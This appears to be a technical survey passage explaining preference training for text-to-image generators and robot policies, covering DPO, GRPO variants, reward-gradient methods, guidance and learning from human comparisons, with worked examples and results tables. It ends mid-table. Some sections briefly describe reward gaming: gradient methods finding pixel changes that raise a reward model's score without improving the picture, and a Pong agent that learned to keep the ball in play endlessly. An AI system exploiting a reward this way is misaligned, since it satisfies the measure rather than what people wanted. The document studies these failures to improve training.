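Diffusion-DPO usually trains on a fixed set of pictures. Reinforcement learning lets the model learn from pictures it has just made. In 2023, a method called DDPO treated each denoising step as an action and gave every step credit for the finished picture's score. With y_k for the canvas after step k and θ for the network's weights, the direction of each update, as Wu, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Alignment on Diffusion Model*, set it out, is

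$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(x, y) \sum_k \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_{k+1} \mid y_k, x)\Big]$$

The probability of a whole picture isn't feasible to compute, but the probability of a single denoising step is easy to compute if the step is partly random. DDPO had no KL penalty, but DPOK, another method from 2023, added one and produced better pictures with it than without it.

Flow models complicate this, because once the starting noise is fixed, each step leads to exactly one next canvas. *Flow-GRPO* therefore adds noise at every step, and corrects the direction of movement so that the overall mix of finished pictures stays the same:

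$$y_{k+1} = \mu(y_k, x) + s\,z$$

Here μ is the canvas the network predicts, z is fresh random noise, and s is the amount of noise, which the developer sets in advance.

Suppose one pixel has a predicted brightness of 0.50, with s = 0.1, and random noise moves it to 0.60. If the finished poster scores better than others from the same prompt, training moves the prediction towards 0.60. Moving it to 0.52, for example, makes the step that happened about 20% more likely. If the poster scores worse, training moves the prediction away from 0.60. Training does this for every pixel at every step.

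The scores are for a group of pictures made from one prompt, 24 in the version the developers released. Flow-GRPO computes advantages as GRPO does for text, but also divides them by the group's standard deviation. If one poster in four gets the pianist's hands right and scores 1 while the others score 0, the advantages are +1.73 for the good poster and −0.58 for the others. As with text, the model learns nothing from a group with equal scores. All 24 pictures fail 1.5% of the time when the model succeeds on 16% of attempts, and 79% of the time when it succeeds on 1%.

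Flow-GRPO raised the score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, the test of objects, colours, numbers and positions, from 0.63 to 0.95. The model might have learned new abilities, or only become more consistent at what it could already do. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, distinguished between these possibilities by generating 32 pictures per prompt before and after training, on prompts that the training had not used. They required the exact number of objects, a stricter rule than GenEval's own.

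| Skill | Correct before | Correct after | Original model's pictures needed to match one new picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 84% | 98% | 4 |
| Two objects | 50% | 95% | 10 |
| Counting | 55% | 94% | 8 |
| Colours | 71% | 89% | 5 |
| Colours of two objects | 37% | 79% | 8 |
| Positions | 16% | 94% | More than 128 |

The figures in the last column hold only if someone always picks a correct picture when there is one. For most skills, training mainly removed the need to make several pictures and choose among them. When the automatic judge that had supplied the reward picked the best of eight pictures from the original model, this recovered 90% of the gain from training on the first five skills but only 41% on positions.

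On position prompts, by contrast, the original model failed all 32 attempts at each of 31 prompts, including "a cup left of an umbrella", yet the trained model succeeded on them 93% of the time. It could not have learned this by repeating lucky successes on those prompts. Zhang and Liu suggest that the failures had a common cause, which was that the words describing positions had little effect on where the model placed objects. Successes on other prompts could then correct this problem for every prompt, because the model uses the same weights for all of them.

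The KL penalty can preserve the original model's mistakes as well as its abilities. When prompted for a purple bear, the original model drew a toy, which the automatic judge classified as a teddy bear and rejected. The model trained with the penalty still drew toys. A model trained without the penalty drew bears that the judge accepted, but always in the same pale style.

GenEval's reward is an automatic check that hardly measures taste. Flow-GRPO also trained a separate model on PickScore and raised its average PickScore from 21.72 to 23.31, according to the survey by Ma and colleagues. Since PickScore was both the training signal and the measure, the increase does not show that people liked the new pictures better.

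*DiffusionNFT* (2025) avoids the probabilities of steps altogether. It generates pictures, scores them, adds noise to the finished results and returns to ordinary denoising training. For each noisy picture, let v\* be the true direction from noise to picture, v_old the prediction of the model that made the picture, and v the prediction of the model in training. The score, rescaled so that 0 is worst, 0.5 average and 1 best, is q. With the method's strength setting at 1, the loss is

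$$L = q\,\lVert v - v^{*}\rVert^2 + (1-q)\,\lVert (2v_{\text{old}} - v) - v^{*}\rVert^2$$

Suppose the true direction for one pixel is 1.0 and the old prediction was 0.8. For the best picture, the loss is lowest when the new prediction v is 1.0, so the model learns to reproduce that picture. For the worst, the loss is lowest at v = 0.6, which is equally far from the old prediction in the opposite direction. An average picture leaves the prediction at 0.8. Because the method doesn't use the probability of each step, it doesn't need the extra noise that Flow-GRPO adds during generation.

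### Following the reward model's gradient

Reinforcement learning uses only the score of a finished picture. But a reward model is itself a neural network, so software can also calculate how the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The chain rule carries that information back through the denoising steps to the generator's weights:

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial r}{\partial y} \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial \theta}$$

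The developers of the ImageReward model created ReFL, an early method of this kind. DRaFT sends the gradient through the whole chain of steps, which takes a lot of memory because it needs the network's intermediate results from every step. To save memory, DRaFT recomputes some of these results and trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. A variant, DRaFT-K, sends the gradient through only the last K steps. This takes less memory and computation, but it may improve a poster's layout less, because the early steps largely determine the layout.

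A gradient contains much more information than a single score, so training can progress faster. *DanceGRPO*, which also adapts GRPO to images and video, compares its method with two others on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The model's HPS-v2.1 score started at 0.239, and rose to 0.297 with DDPO, 0.357 with ReFL and 0.365 with DanceGRPO. In this test, the gradient method (ReFL) therefore scored higher than the older reinforcement learning method (DDPO) but slightly lower than the newer one. All three methods optimised the same score that was used to compare them, so the results don't show whether people would agree with it.

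| Method | What it needs | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | Preference pairs | Running two models on each pair | Fixed pairs stop resembling what the model makes |
| Flow-GRPO | Any score, including an automatic check | Generating many pictures per prompt | No signal when every picture fails |
| DiffusionNFT | Any score | Generating and scoring new pictures | No signal when all scores are equal |
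| ReFL and DRaFT | A reward model with a usable gradient | Memory | Pixel changes that raise the score without improving the picture |

All three methods that maximise a score risk exploiting a reward model's errors, but gradients directly identify the pixel changes that would do so. Using gradients also rules out rewards such as an object-counting program that returns a whole number, because a small change in one pixel usually leaves the count unchanged.

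### Applying preferences while the picture forms

Developers can also apply preferences during generation, using a technique that most image generators already rely on. *Classifier-free guidance* makes a picture follow its caption more closely by exaggerating the caption's effect. At each step, the network makes one prediction with the caption, v_x, and one with an empty caption, v_∅. The software then combines them:

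$$\hat{v} = v_{\varnothing} + w\,(v_x - v_{\varnothing})$$

At w = 1, the result is the prediction with the caption. If the prediction for a pixel is 0.3 with the caption and 0.2 without it, then w = 5 gives 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.7. The network must be able to predict without a caption, so developers remove the captions from some of its training examples.

Jiang and colleagues put preferences in the caption's place. They briefly fine-tuned a copy of the model with Diffusion-DPO and kept the original. During generation, the software exaggerates the difference between the two:

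$$\hat{v} = v_{\text{ref}} + w\,(v_{\text{DPO}} - v_{\text{ref}})$$

The copy needs only light training, because w can amplify a small difference. In a second version, the researchers fine-tuned one copy on preferred pictures and another on rejected ones, and used the difference between the two instead.

Jiang and colleagues compared the results with pictures from the original Stable Diffusion XL, using six automatic scores and two sets of prompts. Ordinary Diffusion-DPO won 65.2% of these comparisons on average, the first guidance method 70.3% and the second 70.8%. Scores rose until w reached about 6 and then fell. Guidance with the original model doubles the generation time, but they also trained a single model to imitate the combined prediction, which removes most of the extra time. The comparisons with other methods include no human ratings.

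An adjustable w gives users a control that ordinary fine-tuning lacks. Someone who finds the results too glossy could lower w without retraining the model. But w changes only how strongly the model follows the taste in the training pairs, so a user with different taste would need a model trained on other data.

A third method adds the reward model's gradient to each generation step. Weak guidance barely changes the picture, while strong guidance produces visible artefacts. Ouyang, Xie and colleagues (2026) show this with a cockatoo in sunglasses in *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation*. They instead trained a small network to predict from an unfinished picture how well the finished one was likely to score, and used that network's smoother gradient. With a single-step generator, this roughly matched fine-tuned models on automatic scores and required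 at least 60% less computation.

### Making human labels go further

Diffusion-DPO usually trains on most of Pick-a-Pic, whose second version has 851,293 pairs, excluding ties. *SAIL* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether 50,000 of them, about 6%, are enough.

The researchers first trained a model on these pairs with Diffusion-DPO. Such a model can also score pictures. In the example with β = 50, the preferred poster's score is 50 × (0.10 − 0.09) = 0.5 and the other's is 50 × (0.10 − 0.12) = −1. In each later round, the model made eight pictures for every new prompt and scored them this way, averaging over ten random draws of noise. The highest- and lowest-scoring pictures became a new preference pair. They mixed these pairs with the human ones and trained the model again.

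| Stable Diffusion XL | Human pairs | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 22.13 | 0.689 | 26.80 |
| Diffusion-DPO on the full data | About 800,000 | 22.59 | 0.934 | 27.27 |
| Diffusion-DPO on the small set | 50,000 | 22.40 | 0.871 | 27.08 |
| SAIL after two rounds | 50,000 | 22.51 | 0.984 | 27.32 |

SAIL beat the model trained on the full data on two of these scores but not on PickScore, where it made up only part of the difference. PickScore is arguably the most relevant of the three because it was trained on Pick-a-Pic users' choices, so it is closest to the taste that both models were supposed to learn.

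Self-labelling cannot supply new information about what people want, and it can amplify the model's mistakes. When He and colleagues left the human pairs out of the second round with an older model, all the reported scores were lower than when they included the pairs. Pictures generated from different starting noise also began to look alike.

Zhao and colleagues took a different approach, called Rich Preference Optimization (RPO). A vision-language model first writes a critique of a generated picture, and a second one turns the critique into short editing instructions. For the recital poster, the critique might be "the pianist's hands hover above the keyboard", and the instruction might be "place both hands on the keys". An image editor then makes the change while keeping most of the original picture.

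Edits often fail, so a reward model scores each edited picture and its original, and the higher-scoring one becomes the preferred picture in the pair. In one test, ImageReward scored about 60% of the edited pictures higher than their originals.

Two posters generated from different starting noise differ in lighting, composition and much else, and the label does not record which difference mattered. If one poster is an edited copy of the other, the pair has fewer irrelevant differences. CrossPairs similarly kept the picture constant and changed the caption. Using two similar images might have a drawback, since training on pairs of similar answers made text models less likely to produce the preferred answers.

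With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average ImageReward was 0.28 after training on 100,000 human-labelled pairs, 0.36 after training on 200,000, and 0.44 after training on 100,000 human-labelled and 100,000 edited pairs. On PickScore, the edited pairs were about as good as the additional human-labelled ones (20.75 against 20.74). With Stable Diffusion XL, adding edited pairs lowered PickScore slightly, from 21.92 to 21.89. The edited pairs look like a useful supplement when human labels are scarce, but Zhao and colleagues evaluated the trained models only with automatic scores, so it is uncertain how much people would notice the difference.

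### Training without a single scale

Diffusion-DPO inherits the Bradley-Terry assumption that preferences fit a single scale. This assumption fails for the three raters, since two prefer poster A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. The posters get equal scores, so training doesn't change how often the model draws each one. If it draws A 90% of the time and B and C 5% each, a model that always draws C would beat it in about 64% of comparisons.

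Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, therefore treat training as a game between two models. Their method, Diffusion Nash Preference Optimization, starts from the probability that people prefer a picture from one model to a picture from the other. With λ for the strength of the KL penalty, the first model tries to maximise the following quantity and the second to minimise it:

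$$J(\pi_1, \pi_2) = P(\pi_1 \succ \pi_2) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\pi_1 \Vert \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda\,\text{KL}(\pi_2 \Vert \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

At a *Nash equilibrium*, neither model can do better by changing on its own. With the three posters and no penalty, the equilibrium is to draw each one a third of the time. A rival that always draws the same poster then wins half the comparisons.

In practice, the model plays against its own previous version. The software generates eight pictures per prompt, makes a pair from the best and the worst, and applies a modified Diffusion-DPO loss. The modification replaces the reference model's error with a weighted average of two errors:

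$$\gamma\,E_{\text{ref}}(y) + (1-\gamma)\,E_{\text{prev}}(y)$$

E_prev is the error of the model from the previous round. At γ = 1, the method reduces to online Diffusion-DPO. Equal weights gave the best overall results for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

With Stable Diffusion XL, the method's pictures beat the original model's in 77.7% of comparisons on Pick-a-Pic prompts, against 74.2% for online Diffusion-DPO. On another set of prompts, the figures were 77.0% and 72.0%. But these experiments did not really test cyclic preferences. To find the best and worst pictures, Hu and colleagues averaged the rankings from five automatic scores, which gives each of the eight pictures a single number and so rules out cycles. They used the same five scores to judge the results. The improvement is better evidence for using the previous model as a second anchor than for dropping the single scale.

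### What production models use

Companies now use preference training when building commercial image and video generators. Ma and colleagues list Stable Diffusion 3 and the video models HunyuanVideo and Wan among those that use RLHF or DPO. The most detailed recent account is of Qwen-Image-2.0, an image generator from Alibaba. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning stage that uses reward models trained on human judgements, with separate models for different qualities. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains how that stage works.

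For new pictures, one reward model scores how well the picture matches the prompt, and another scores its beauty and texture. A third scores portraits for attractive faces, realistic skin and the absence of errors such as the wrong number of fingers. For edited pictures, the rewards measure whether the model carried out the instruction and whether a person's face is still recognisable. A form of GRPO then trains one model to generate pictures and another to edit them. Finally, a single model learns to reproduce the denoising directions of both.

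Xu and colleagues chose ratings from 1 to 5 over pairwise comparisons. Their reward model gives each rating a probability and takes the weighted average, so a 60% chance of 4 and a 40% chance of 5 make 4.4. They found that training against this model gave better textures and fewer errors than training against one built from pairs. They argue that a rating also records *how good* a picture is. This seems to conflict with the experiments in which people were more accurate when comparing than when rating. However, the evidence is example pictures, and the people who compared pairs had different instructions, which put matching the prompt and avoiding distortion ahead of beauty. GRPO compares only pictures made for the same prompt, so any advantage would have to come from more accurate gaps between scores rather than from their absolute level.

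When the developers used guidance both to generate the training pictures and to calculate the updates, training became unstable and the pictures eventually collapsed. Without any guidance, the model gradually lost artistic styles and knowledge of the world. Using guidance only to generate the pictures avoided both problems.

The finished model gained 78 points in a text-to-image arena, which compares models' pictures in pairs, and 93 points in an arena for editing. On the usual Elo scale, these gains mean the new model should beat its predecessor about 61% of the time in the first arena and 63% in the second. Xu and colleagues also report a rise from 55.23 to 57.84 on their own benchmark. These improvements are modest compared with Flow-GRPO's gain on GenEval, but Qwen-Image-2.0 started as a stronger model, and its developers were trying to improve many qualities at once.

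## Training a robot by comparing its movements

Someone who wants a robot to carry a full mug of coffee gently can watch two attempts and say which was gentler, but may be unable to demonstrate the movement well. They would have to steer an arm with six or seven joints by remote control, and they might spill more coffee than the robot does. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) points out that even experts have trouble operating robots with more than a few joints, and that their demonstrations are usually less than ideal. People's demonstrations can also differ from their preferences. Someone who drives fast, for example, may want a self-driving car to go more slowly.

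Specifying the movement is hard too, because somebody has to turn "gently" into a formula that uses the robot's sensor readings. For some preferences this works. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SmoothVLA*, measured the *jerk* of a movement, which is the rate at which its acceleration changes. A VLA trained by imitation had an average jerk of 0.374 m/s³, and one trained with reinforcement learning only to complete its tasks had 0.402. They then changed the reward to

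$$R = \text{success} \times (1 - 0.2 \times \text{average jerk})$$

where success is 1 or 0. Movements became 13.8% smoother than with the success-only reward, and nobody had to compare anything. Comparisons are most useful for preferences that people recognise but cannot measure, such as whether a movement looks careful to somebody standing next to the robot.

### Scoring clips of a second or two

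The method is older than today's robot policies. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots from scratch, without demonstrations. A person saw two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, called them equal or skipped the pair. The reward model gave every moment a score r, and the predicted choice depended on the totals for the two clips:

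$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t r(o_t^A, a_t^A) - \sum_t r(o_t^B, a_t^B)\Big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a sum in place of a single score. The person never says which moment of a clip was bad, but if the robot stumbles in many of the rejected clips, stumbling ends up with a low score. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answered at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious.

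While people answered, reinforcement learning trained the robot to raise its total score, and the next clips came from the improved robot. With 700 comparisons, this method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward in eight standard tasks. Each answer took three to five seconds, so 700 took less than an hour. The researchers made 900 comparisons themselves to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright. It is unclear how to write a reward for such backflips, and a person could hardly demonstrate them with the robot's body.

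The comparisons had to continue throughout training. When they all came from the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the goal. In the video game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it kept the ball in play endlessly.

### Choosing which movements to compare

The software learns little from many pairs because it can already predict the answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained three reward models and asked people about the pairs on which the models' predictions disagreed most. They call this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

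Bıyık and Sadigh chose pairs more carefully. They described each movement y by a few measured features φ(y), such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars, and assumed that U(y) = w·φ(y), where the unknown weights w represent how much the person cares about each feature. The software keeps 1,000 guesses at w that fit the answers so far, and looks for the pair that achieves

$$\max_{A,B}\; \min\Big\{\mathbb{E}_w\big[1 - P(A \succ B \mid w)\big],\; \mathbb{E}_w\big[1 - P(B \succ A \mid w)\big]\Big\}$$

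The first term is roughly the share of guesses that the software could discard if the person chose A, and the second is the share if they chose B. Suppose 900 of 1,000 guesses favour A in one pair, but the guesses split evenly on another pair. Asking about the first pair might eliminate only 100 guesses, but asking about the second eliminates 500 whichever answer the person gives, so the software asks about the second. In practice, an answer makes the conflicting guesses less likely instead of eliminating them, because the person may have made a mistake.

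Finding the best pair took between 79 and 189 seconds per question, which is too long to keep someone waiting, so Bıyık and Sadigh picked ten questions at a time. The software collected the 200 most informative pairs, then repeatedly dropped the less informative of the two most similar pairs until ten were left. That cut the time to about four to six seconds per question, but people may have to answer more questions because the software learns nothing from their answers until it has all ten. Bıyık and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, later chose batches with determinantal point processes, probability models that favour sets of dissimilar items.

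Ten people tried the 2018 method, answering 150 questions about simulated driving and about tossing a ball towards two baskets. About 70 answers were enough to produce sensible driving, and 100 were enough for tossing. People disagreed about which basket was better, and one preferred collisions to leaving the road. So few answers were enough partly because the researchers had reduced each task to four features. The method could not have learned a preference outside those features, such as how abruptly a passenger likes the car to brake.

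### Adapting a robot that can already do the task

Today's robot policies learn a task by imitation, so comparisons only have to change how they perform it. In *FDPP*, Chen, Jha and colleagues (2025) applied RLHF to a diffusion policy in simulation. They labelled 1,024 pairs of single moments from the robot's attempts and trained a reward model on them. They then fine-tuned the policy using PPO with a KL penalty, treating each denoising step as an action, as DDPO does for pictures.

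In one task, the robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target, with an added preference for keeping the pusher out of one part of the table. The policy learned to go round that area, but it took about twice as many steps and its success rate fell from 98% to 90%. In another task, the robot stacks two blocks. Adding a preference for centring the upper block reduced the final offset from 3.91 cm to 0.94 cm and raised the success rate from 88% to 92%, probably because a centred block is less likely to fall off.

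The learned reward doesn't measure whether the robot finishes the task, so the KL penalty has to preserve that ability. When Chen and colleagues made the penalty too small, the pushing policy could no longer do its task. Because the reward scores one image at a time, it can also reflect where the pusher is but not how smoothly it is moving.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, skipped the reward model and applied DPO to whole attempts. Physics also affects how probable an attempt is, but it is the same for the trained model and the reference model, so it cancels:

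$$\log \frac{P(y)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \sum_t \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid o_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid o_t)}$$

Their robot policy, OpenVLA, outputs movements as tokens, so the remaining probabilities are easy to compute. Zhang and colleagues considered human ranking too slow and expensive. Instead, a language model wrote cost functions for each stage of a task, covering matters such as collisions and the length of the path. The software ranked attempts by these costs, by whether they succeeded and by how probable the policy itself made them. Changing the costs produced policies with different priorities, here on a real robot:

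| Trained for | Collision rate | Average steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.3% | 142 | 34.6% |
| Safety | 29.8% | 146 | 54.3% |
| Efficiency | 58.5% | 126 | 51.7% |
| Completing the task | 38.6% | 132 | 58.5% |

The efficient policy was the fastest, but it collided more often than the one trained only by imitation. A preference for speed does not include a preference for avoiding nearby objects, such as a vase next to the mug.

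A single label for a whole attempt also doesn't show which movement was at fault. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collect more precise pairs in *FlowPRO*. When the operator sees a mistake coming, they rewind the robot to the moment before the mistake began. A headset shows them how the scene looked then. They put the objects back to match and steer the robot through the correct movement. The failed movement becomes the rejected half of the pair, and the correction becomes the preferred half. For points along the failed path, the software also computes a smooth movement back to the corrected path.

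Their policies are flow models, so they score movements by denoising error, as Diffusion-DPO does for pictures. A score of zero means no change from the reference model. To stop DPO from lowering both scores in a pair, Wu and colleagues add a term that is smallest when both are zero:

$$L = -\log\sigma(r_+ - r_-) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{r \in \{r_+,\, r_-\}} \big[\log\sigma(r) + \log\sigma(-r)\big]$$

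Here are three cases, two of which have the same gap between the scores:

| Preferred score r₊ | Rejected score r₋ | DPO term | Extra term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.08 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.13 | 1.63 | 1.75 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.13 | 2.36 | 2.49 |

DPO alone rates the last two rows equally. With the extra term, making both movements less likely is worse than not training at all.

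Wu and colleagues also train the policy to imitate the corrections. They tested the method on a two-armed robot that packed cosmetics, capped pens, plugged in USB connectors and filled a pencil case. After three rounds, each with 30 to 89 pairs per task, the robot succeeded in 92% to 99% of attempts. The method beat all four of the methods they compared it with on every task.

A test on the cosmetics task shows how much each part contributed after one round:

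| Training on the corrections | Familiar starting positions | New starting positions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 13% | 5% |
| DPO and imitation | 87% | 70% |
| Imitation only | 90% | 75% |
| Full method | 94% | 91% |

When objects started in familiar positions, most of the success came from imitating the operator's corrections. The failed movement in each pair mattered more when objects started in new positions. FlowPRO therefore depends on an operator who can demonstrate the right movement, which the person with the coffee may not be able to do.

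### Keeping the best attempts

*PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asks less of the user, who only has to pick the attempts they like best. It also has the harder goal of reaching movements that the original policy almost never makes. For example, if a robot always lifts a cube about 11 cm, no pair of its attempts contains a 20 cm lift for the user to choose.

In each round the robot makes N attempts and the user keeps the best m. In the simulated experiments with a VLA, N was 40, and the software kept the top 40% of the successful attempts. One network then learns two versions of the behaviour. It learns from all successful attempts so far when given the ordinary instruction, and only from recent preferred attempts when the same instruction has a special marker in front. For the robot's next N attempts, the software applies guidance of strength w, which exaggerates the difference between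 the two versions, just as guidance in an image generator exaggerates the effect of a caption.

To see why this should help, take an attempt that is better than a fraction F of what the current policy produces. The user keeps it if at most m − 1 of the other N − 1 attempts are better, which has probability

$$g(F) = \sum_{j=0}^{m-1} \binom{N-1}{j} (1-F)^{j}\, F^{\,N-1-j}$$

When two of five attempts are kept, this probability is F⁴ + 4(1 − F)F³. An attempt at the 90th percentile (F = 0.9) has a 0.95 probability of entering the preferred set, about three times the 0.31 probability for an attempt of median quality (F = 0.5).

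By Bayes' rule, preferred attempts follow the distribution p(y)g/(m/N), where p is the current policy's distribution over attempts. Ideal guidance raises the ratio of the two distributions to the power w:

$$p_w(y) \propto p(y)\left(\frac{p_{\text{preferred}}(y)}{p(y)}\right)^{w} \propto p(y)\, g(F)^{w}$$

At w = 1 the robot would simply reproduce the preferred attempts. At w = 3 the threefold advantage becomes 3.03³, or about 28. Rho and colleagues used w = 5, at which it would exceed 250. They prove that in this ideal case a larger w never lowers the average utility, because

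$$\frac{d}{dw}\,\mathbb{E}[U] = \text{Cov}\big(U, \log g\big) \ge 0$$

The covariance cannot be negative, because attempts with higher utility are at least as likely to be kept as those with lower utility. As implemented, the method differs from the ideal case because the first version of the behaviour learns from successes in all rounds, not only those of the current policy.

The formula only makes existing movements more or less common, and an attempt with probability zero would stay at zero, so the formula alone does not explain how the robot finds new movements. The real system can produce them because guidance acts on the network's predictions. Suppose the ordinary version raises the gripper by 1.0 cm in the next moment and the preferred version by 1.2 cm. With w = 5, the robot raises it by 1.0 + 5 × 0.2 = 2.0 cm, which may be more than in any recorded attempt. If the robot still completes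 the task, the user can prefer that attempt in the next round, but an attempt in which it drops the cube does not enter the training data.

### How far the movements shifted

Rho and colleagues tried this on a real robot arm whose task was to put a red cube on a plate. The VLA they started from, π0.5, could not do the task, so they first fine-tuned it on 100 demonstrations. They then selected for higher lifts. After three rounds of 50 attempts, the cube's maximum height rose from 10.7 cm to 19.8 cm, enough to clear an obstacle. Three more rounds added only 0.6 cm.

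The original policy's lift heights had a standard deviation of about 2.9 cm, or 27.2% of their average. If they followed a bell curve, about one attempt in a thousand would have reached 19.8 cm, so the first 50 attempts probably did not include such a lift. After three rounds, that height was typical.

Selecting for speed cut the average time from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds over five rounds of 30 attempts. Selecting for distance taught the robot to throw the cube about 4.5 times as far as it did at first. In all three experiments, the success rate stayed above 90% in most rounds.

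Simulated tasks showed more of a trade-off between changing the robot's movements and completing the task. Movements became 25% to 38% faster within 400 attempts, and the robot lifted a bowl 65% higher within 320. The success rate mostly stayed above 90% for the first half of the change, then fell by 20% to 30% as the movements became more extreme.

The researchers also compared PrefPI in simulation with four other methods, including FDPP, plain imitation of the preferred attempts, and a version of DPO. Each method received the same number of labels. PrefPI changed the movements most in two of three tasks, which were to drop a can farther to one side and to move it faster. Imitation barely changed them, as expected from the formula at w = 1. DPO had a smaller effect than PrefPI and was unstable until the researchers limited how strongly it could steer the robot away from rejected movements.

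FDPP did best on the third task, in which the gripper should take a detour on its way to an object. It took a larger detour and succeeded more often, while PrefPI's success rate fell to about 30%. But FDPP made about twice as many attempts, because it needs unlabelled ones for reinforcement learning. It also achieved no meaningful improvement on the speed task.

PrefPI helps less when the robot already does what the user wants some of the time. When the starting policies succeeded in about half their attempts and success was the only preference, simply imitating the successful attempts worked about as well as PrefPI, and slightly better on two of three tasks.

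### Why the starting policy needs variety

In the failed detour task, the starting policy's attempts were unusually similar. Over 250 attempts, the detour averaged 1.90 cm with a standard deviation of 0.022 cm. The best attempts therefore hardly differed from the worst, and guidance could exaggerate almost nothing except noise.

Rho and colleagues tested this explanation by training two policies on 100 artificial demonstrations each. In both sets the robot lifted a bowl to 15 cm on average, but the heights ranged from 12.5 to 17.5 cm in one and only from 14 to 16 cm in the other. After PrefPI, the policy trained on the wider range reached about 24 cm and still succeeded more than 85% of the time, while the other reached about 20 cm and succeeded about half the time.

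This complicates the usual advice to fine-tune robots on clean, consistent demonstrations. Consistency makes the first version efficient but may make the robot harder for its owner to adjust later. The evidence comes from one task with three training runs per policy, so it is unclear how much variety in the demonstrations a developer should keep.

### Who ranks the attempts

Comparisons of simulated movements are cheap. For their video-game experiments, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. On a real robot, somebody also has to run each attempt and put the objects back. In PrefPI's speed experiment, 150 attempts of 10.8 to 19.8 seconds each add up to between 27 and 50 minutes of movement, not counting the resets.

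Picking the best of a batch can provide more information than comparing the same attempts in separate pairs. There are about 63 billion ways to choose 16 attempts out of 40, so one selection can contain up to 36 bits of information. Comparing the 40 attempts in 20 separate pairs would provide at most 20 bits. However, picking from the batch requires the user to remember or rewatch 40 similar movements, which is harder than choosing between two.

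Many researchers avoid the expense by leaving people out. Chen, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Conditioning via Track-Following Preference Optimization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, build preference pairs from existing recordings because running the robot and having experts rank its attempts is costly. For the same reason, *R2S-Eval* (2026) uses a vision-language model to compare videos of different robot policies. *Robometer* (2026) trains a general reward model on comparisons of whole videos. An earlier method, RL-VLM-F, shows a model only the last frame of each attempt, which can show that the mug's handle faces outward but not that the coffee nearly spilled on the way.

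Experiments that use labels from people are small. For *PAWS* (2026), ten people compared simulated attempts at pressing a button and opening a door, giving 500 comparisons for each task.

PrefPI's results provide less evidence about human preferences than its description suggests. In the simulated VLA experiments, software ranked the attempts by a measured quantity, such as the greatest height of the bowl. Rho and colleagues do not state who or what ranked the real robot's attempts, but height, time and throwing distance are all easy to measure. A developer who can measure the goal could also use that measurement directly as a reward, as *SmoothVLA* does with jerk. Comparisons are worth collecting for preferences that are hard to measure, such as carrying coffee in a way that looks careful, and the experiments do not show whether PrefPI can teach a robot those.

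They also do not show how well the method works with inconsistent users. A measured height always gives the same ranking, but people change their minds and miss details. The selection formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. If the user picks two of the five attempts at random in one round out of five, the chance of keeping a median attempt rises from 0.31 to 0.33, and the chance for one at the 90th percentile falls from 0.95 to 0.84. Guidance of strength 3 then favours the better attempt by a factor of 16 instead of 28, so random mistakes would slow the robot's progress without reversing it. A consistent mistake would be more serious. If a user judged carefulness mainly by how slowly the arm moved, guidance would exaggerate the slowness in every round.

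## Telling a robot in words how to do a task

Users can state many preferences about a robot's movements instead of conveying them through comparisons, although this helps only if the words change what the robot does. Saying "Pick it up by the handle" takes two seconds, whereas PrefPI needed 150 attempts to teach a robot to lift a cube higher.

### Scoring the manner separately from the goal

In LIBERO-PeRM, Li and colleagues score whether a robot follows a preference separately from whether it completes the task. The benchmark has 312 simulated tasks, including some without a preference for comparison, and 37 preferences of three kinds:

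| Kind | What it restricts | Example | What the software checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion (8) | The path or speed of the arm | Keep away from the stove | Distance between the robot's path and the stove |
| Skill (14) | How the robot carries out one step | Pick the mug up by its handle | Points along the movement, and camera images inspected by a vision-language model |
| User profile (15) | Which object or place the robot chooses | The user prefers dairy products | Which objects the robot handled |

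For each attempt n, the software records whether the robot completed the task (gₙ is 1 or 0) and gives a mark dₙ of 0, ¼, ¾ or 1 for following the preference. The success rate is the average of gₙ. The satisfaction score is

$$\text{satisfaction} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} g_n\, d_n$$

so a failed attempt adds nothing, however well the arm kept away from the stove. Suppose a robot drops the mug in one of four attempts and gets marks of 1, ¼ and ¼ in the others. Its success rate is 75% and its satisfaction is 37.5%. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the average mark in completed attempts, here 0.5.

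### Robots that had never trained on preferences

Li and colleagues first tested six VLAs without any training on preferences. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Success, no preference | Motion: success | Motion: satisfaction | Skill: success | Skill: satisfaction | Profile: satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.6 | 97.5 | 24.4 | 100.0 | 25.0 | 19.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 91.2 | 70.0 | 7.3 | 64.1 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
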